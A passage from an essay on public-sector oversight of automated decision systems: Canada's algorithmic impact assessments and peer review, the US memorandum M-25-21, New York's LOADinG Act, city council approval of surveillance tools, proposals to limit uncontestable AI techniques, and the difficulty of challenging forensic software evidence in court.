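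Not knowing an answer can have the same effect, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know. If the office didn't know where some of its wage data came from and got ten fewer risk points as a result, its score would be 80, or 47%, and the system would again be at level II. A better rule would give unknown answers the highest risk score, which would also encourage departments to find out.

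The main check on the score is peer review. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers should confirm the level first, and go no further until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. They then examine the data, the model, fairness and readiness to comply with the directive. The department must publish the review or a summary before it launches the system.

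However, the department chooses the reviewer and may pay her, and she cannot block the launch. Her report goes to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, along with a response in which the department may explain why it rejects her recommendations. Level I systems need no review, so if a system's score wrongly puts it at level I, nobody outside the department has to check it.

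The directive's published review would have been more useful against Robodebt than its rule that departments consult their lawyers from the concept stage, because Australia's department did consult its lawyers then. An outside expert who asked how the software turned a yearly total into fortnightly earnings might have put the answer on a public website before the first letter went out, and welfare lawyers would have recognised the problem. Approval by ministers would have added little, since Australian ministers approved Robodebt.

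### How often departments use the directive

Departments publish their assessments on the Open Government Portal. The published assessments include systems that support decisions on veterans' disability and mental health benefits. Others cover face recognition in the passport programme and ArriveCAN, the travel app that checked vaccination records. A more recent one covers a model that helps assess applications to extend study permits.

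The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning system that apparently sorts Employment Insurance work. The system was assessed at level I, which under the rules of the time required no staff training and no approval to operate. That may be reasonable if the software only sets the order in which caseworkers open files, but not if files at the back of the queue wait for months.

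The portal appears to hold a few dozen assessments. According to Government of Canada consultation slides from the third review, there were more than 300 AI projects across 80% of federal institutions in 2019–20. The two figures don't measure compliance, because many of those projects made no decisions about people. The directive also excludes systems from before April 2020 unless departments significantly modify them, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Finding out how many assessments are missing would require a full list of systems. People consulted by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat during the third review asked for a public register, stronger oversight, and better assessments that are easier to find. The government published its first register of AI systems in November 2025.

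According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one. A department can therefore answer truthfully that it tested for bias even though nobody has set a limit on how much bias is acceptable.

The directive is also an instruction to departments, not a statute. Someone harmed by a badly assessed system can challenge the decision itself, but it is much less clear how far a court would treat a missing assessment as a reason to overturn it.

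### The American federal rules

The US government's equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's budget office sent to federal agencies in April 2025. It replaced a stricter memorandum from the Biden administration. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must follow seven practices for such systems:

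- test the system before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment, which somebody at the agency who didn't help develop the system must review;
- monitor its performance and any harm it causes;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight suited to the risk;
- offer the people affected timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- consult users and the public.

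Agencies may use their existing appeal procedures, which is sensible because a separate route for software errors would confuse people who don't know what caused the error. But the memorandum dropped the earlier requirement to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them. A veteran appealing a refusal may therefore not know to ask what the software did with his medical records.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular system by finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Agencies must report waivers to the budget office and publish summaries. The same memorandum makes these officers responsible for speeding up their agencies' use of AI, which gives them a reason to want the system running. Another official, such as the agency's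 inspector general, would be a better judge of whether a waiver is justified.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place, and were to stop using high-impact systems that didn't comply. The budget office does not appear to have published a government-wide count of the systems that agencies fixed, waived or switched off by then. Agencies' yearly inventories of AI uses give some idea and may show which practices each agency claims to follow, but agencies write the entries themselves and outsiders have little means of checking them. An agency can also decide that a system isn't high-impact, for instance because its output is only one factor among several.

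The memorandum would not cover MiDAS because Michigan's agency is not federal, even though unemployment insurance is a joint federal and state programme.

### State laws and council votes

New York's governor signed the LOADinG Act, a law on state agencies' automated systems, in December 2024. As signed, it barred agencies from using these systems in decisions about public assistance, or in others that materially affect people's rights or welfare, without continuing and meaningful human review. It also required an impact assessment at least every two years and made agencies stop using a system if the assessment found discriminatory results. That automatic consequence would have gone further than the federal memorandum. Amendments in early 2025 shifted the law towards disclosure of the tools agencies use in employment decisions and an inventory of AI systems. Someone who loses a benefit in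 New York may not have the protections of the original text.

Some American cities go further with police technology and let elected councillors decide. More than 20 local governments, including Oakland and Seattle, have adopted ordinances requiring this since 2016. The details vary, but a police department that wants number plate readers, for example, must usually publish a report on their effects and a proposed policy for their use. The public can comment at a hearing, and the department can't buy or use the readers unless the council approves them. The department then reports on their use each year. In Oakland, a commission of residents examines the proposal before the council votes.

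A council vote is the only approval in this section that comes from outside the executive branch. Councillors answer to voters, and residents hear about the technology before police use it. But councillors may know little about it, as civil servants said of the Amsterdam politicians discussed earlier, and a majority can approve a tool that mostly affects a minority. Their vote also approves only the system, so somebody else still has to check each result.

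Councils and voters can also weaken approval requirements when they slow things down. San Diego loosened its ordinance in 2024 after reviews of tools the city already used created a long queue. That year, San Francisco voters let police try new surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking approval. A city could shorten the queue by first reviewing the tools that pose the greatest risk to residents and approving harmless ones as a group.

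These ordinances generally cover surveillance, so Joan's council would have no vote on software that stops rent money. The council could adopt the same procedure for benefits software. Councillors would not need to understand the matching rules to ask how many people the software would have wrongly cut off in a trial, and what those people would have lived on until someone noticed the error.

### Should some techniques be off limits?

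A workshop in January 2024 considered what approvers should refuse. It brought together officials, technology companies, researchers and lawyers who represent people in benefit cases. One participant, who has severe physical disabilities, described how hard it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it automated its assessments of need. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the agency's budgeting formula was so unreliable that it violated due process.

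*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes 17 recommendations for government systems that make or support decisions about individuals. Several would have applied directly to the two failures above.

| Recommendation | What it would have meant |
|---|---|
| Software must not replace the criteria in the law | Australia could not have used a yearly average where the law counts fortnightly income |
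| Test the means of challenge on real cases before launch, without leaving anyone in the test worse off | Michigan would have learned that claimants weren't opening the questionnaires |
| Watch the number and kind of challenges, and build in a way to abandon the system | The tribunal's rulings from 2017 would have prompted a decision about Robodebt's future |
| Make federal approval of state programmes depend on contestability | Federal officials could have refused to let Michigan use MiDAS |

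They also want agencies to notify the public before deciding to adopt a system, and to tell each person when software contributed to a decision about her. Like the design proposals described earlier, they call for records that let an agency reproduce any decision. Agencies should write into their contracts that vendors cannot block a challenge by claiming trade secrecy, since that term is much harder to obtain once an agency depends on a vendor.

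Their most contentious point, made in a footnote, is that some AI techniques may be incompatible with contestability and that, "depending on the context, these should not be used". *Challenging the Machine*, a summary in Lawfare by two of the same researchers, drops the qualification about context and says that such techniques "simply should not be used" in decisions about individuals. Neither version lists the techniques.

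Whether a technique is acceptable depends heavily on how it is used. Suppose an office uses a neural network to read the figures on scanned payslips. Nobody can fully explain how it turns pixels into "$1,200", but if it reads "$7,200", Joan can show the payslip to prove the error. If the office stopped her rent because the same kind of network gave her a fraud score of 0.83, she would have no document to disprove the score. A list of banned techniques would therefore either allow too much or forbid too much. An approver could instead ask whether a person with ordinary documents could show that the output is wrong. Landau and colleagues come close to this in their second recommendation, which tells designers to choose techniques that affected people or their representatives can understand.

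An opaque model may make fewer mistakes than a simple one but leave more of them uncorrected. Suppose that, in 100,000 decisions, an opaque model makes 2,000 errors and a simple one makes 3,000. If people correct 10% of the opaque model's errors and half of the simple one's, 1,800 errors remain with the opaque model and 1,500 with the simple one. If they correct only a quarter of the simple model's errors, 2,250 remain and the opaque model does better. The better choice depends on how many people appeal, and the Medicare figures earlier suggest that the number is often small. I would still want an agency to show a large gain in accuracy on real cases before it gave up the possibility of a useful appeal, because each person is owed due process, however accurate the system is on average.

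The researchers wanted binding federal standards that built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. M-25-21 keeps some of their ideas, such as human review and testing before deployment, but does not prohibit techniques that people cannot contest.

### Why AI evidence is hard to challenge in court

A criminal court should be the best place to contest software, because the defendant has a lawyer, the judge is independent, and the prosecution must prove its case. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in or with US public defence, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer. They asked about software that produces evidence, including face recognition, gunshot detectors and programs that interpret DNA.

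DNA programs show how much there can be to dispute. When a sample from a crime scene mixes several people's DNA, the software compares two explanations, for instance that the defendant and two strangers left it, or that three strangers did. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the sample is 1,000 times as probable under the first explanation as under the second, not that there is a 99.9% chance the defendant was there. An analyst must tell the program how many people contributed and which explanations to compare, and different choices can change the ratio. A defence lawyer would therefore want to know what the analyst chose, how other choices would change the ratio, and how the program performs on samples of similarly poor quality.

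The interviewees described three kinds of obstacle. The practices of software companies, police and laboratories often kept them from learning how a tool was built, tested or used. Judges and jurors tended to accept the tool's output uncritically. Defenders needed experts to help them work out what to ask for, what might be wrong and how to explain it, but struggled to find people who were available and willing, or the money to hire them.

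Public defenders' lack of time makes all of this worse. Jin and Salehi cite a survey in which nearly three-quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 400 minor cases or 150 felonies per lawyer per year. In New Orleans, some lawyers had as many as 19,000 minor cases a year, which left about seven minutes for each client, too little time to question a DNA program.

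Even a successful request can leave the software untested. Several interviewees said that when a judge allowed them to examine a tool thoroughly, the prosecution or the company withdrew the evidence. The withdrawal may help that defendant, whose lawyer would be wrong to refuse it, but no court then rules on whether the tool works, and the next defendant's lawyer has to start over. Amsterdam's parking appeals have the same drawback when officials settle them by phone.

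The study covers only the defence side, so prosecutors and companies might give other reasons for withdrawing evidence, such as having enough other evidence. Seventeen interviews also can't show how often any of this happens.

If the accounts are typical, though, a government can't rely on court trials to find out whether a forensic tool works. Whoever approves the purchase should get independent test results on the kinds of samples the laboratory will handle, and a contract that lets defence experts examine the software. The laboratory could also keep a list of the times the tool's results were withdrawn after a challenge and send it to the official responsible for renewing the contract.
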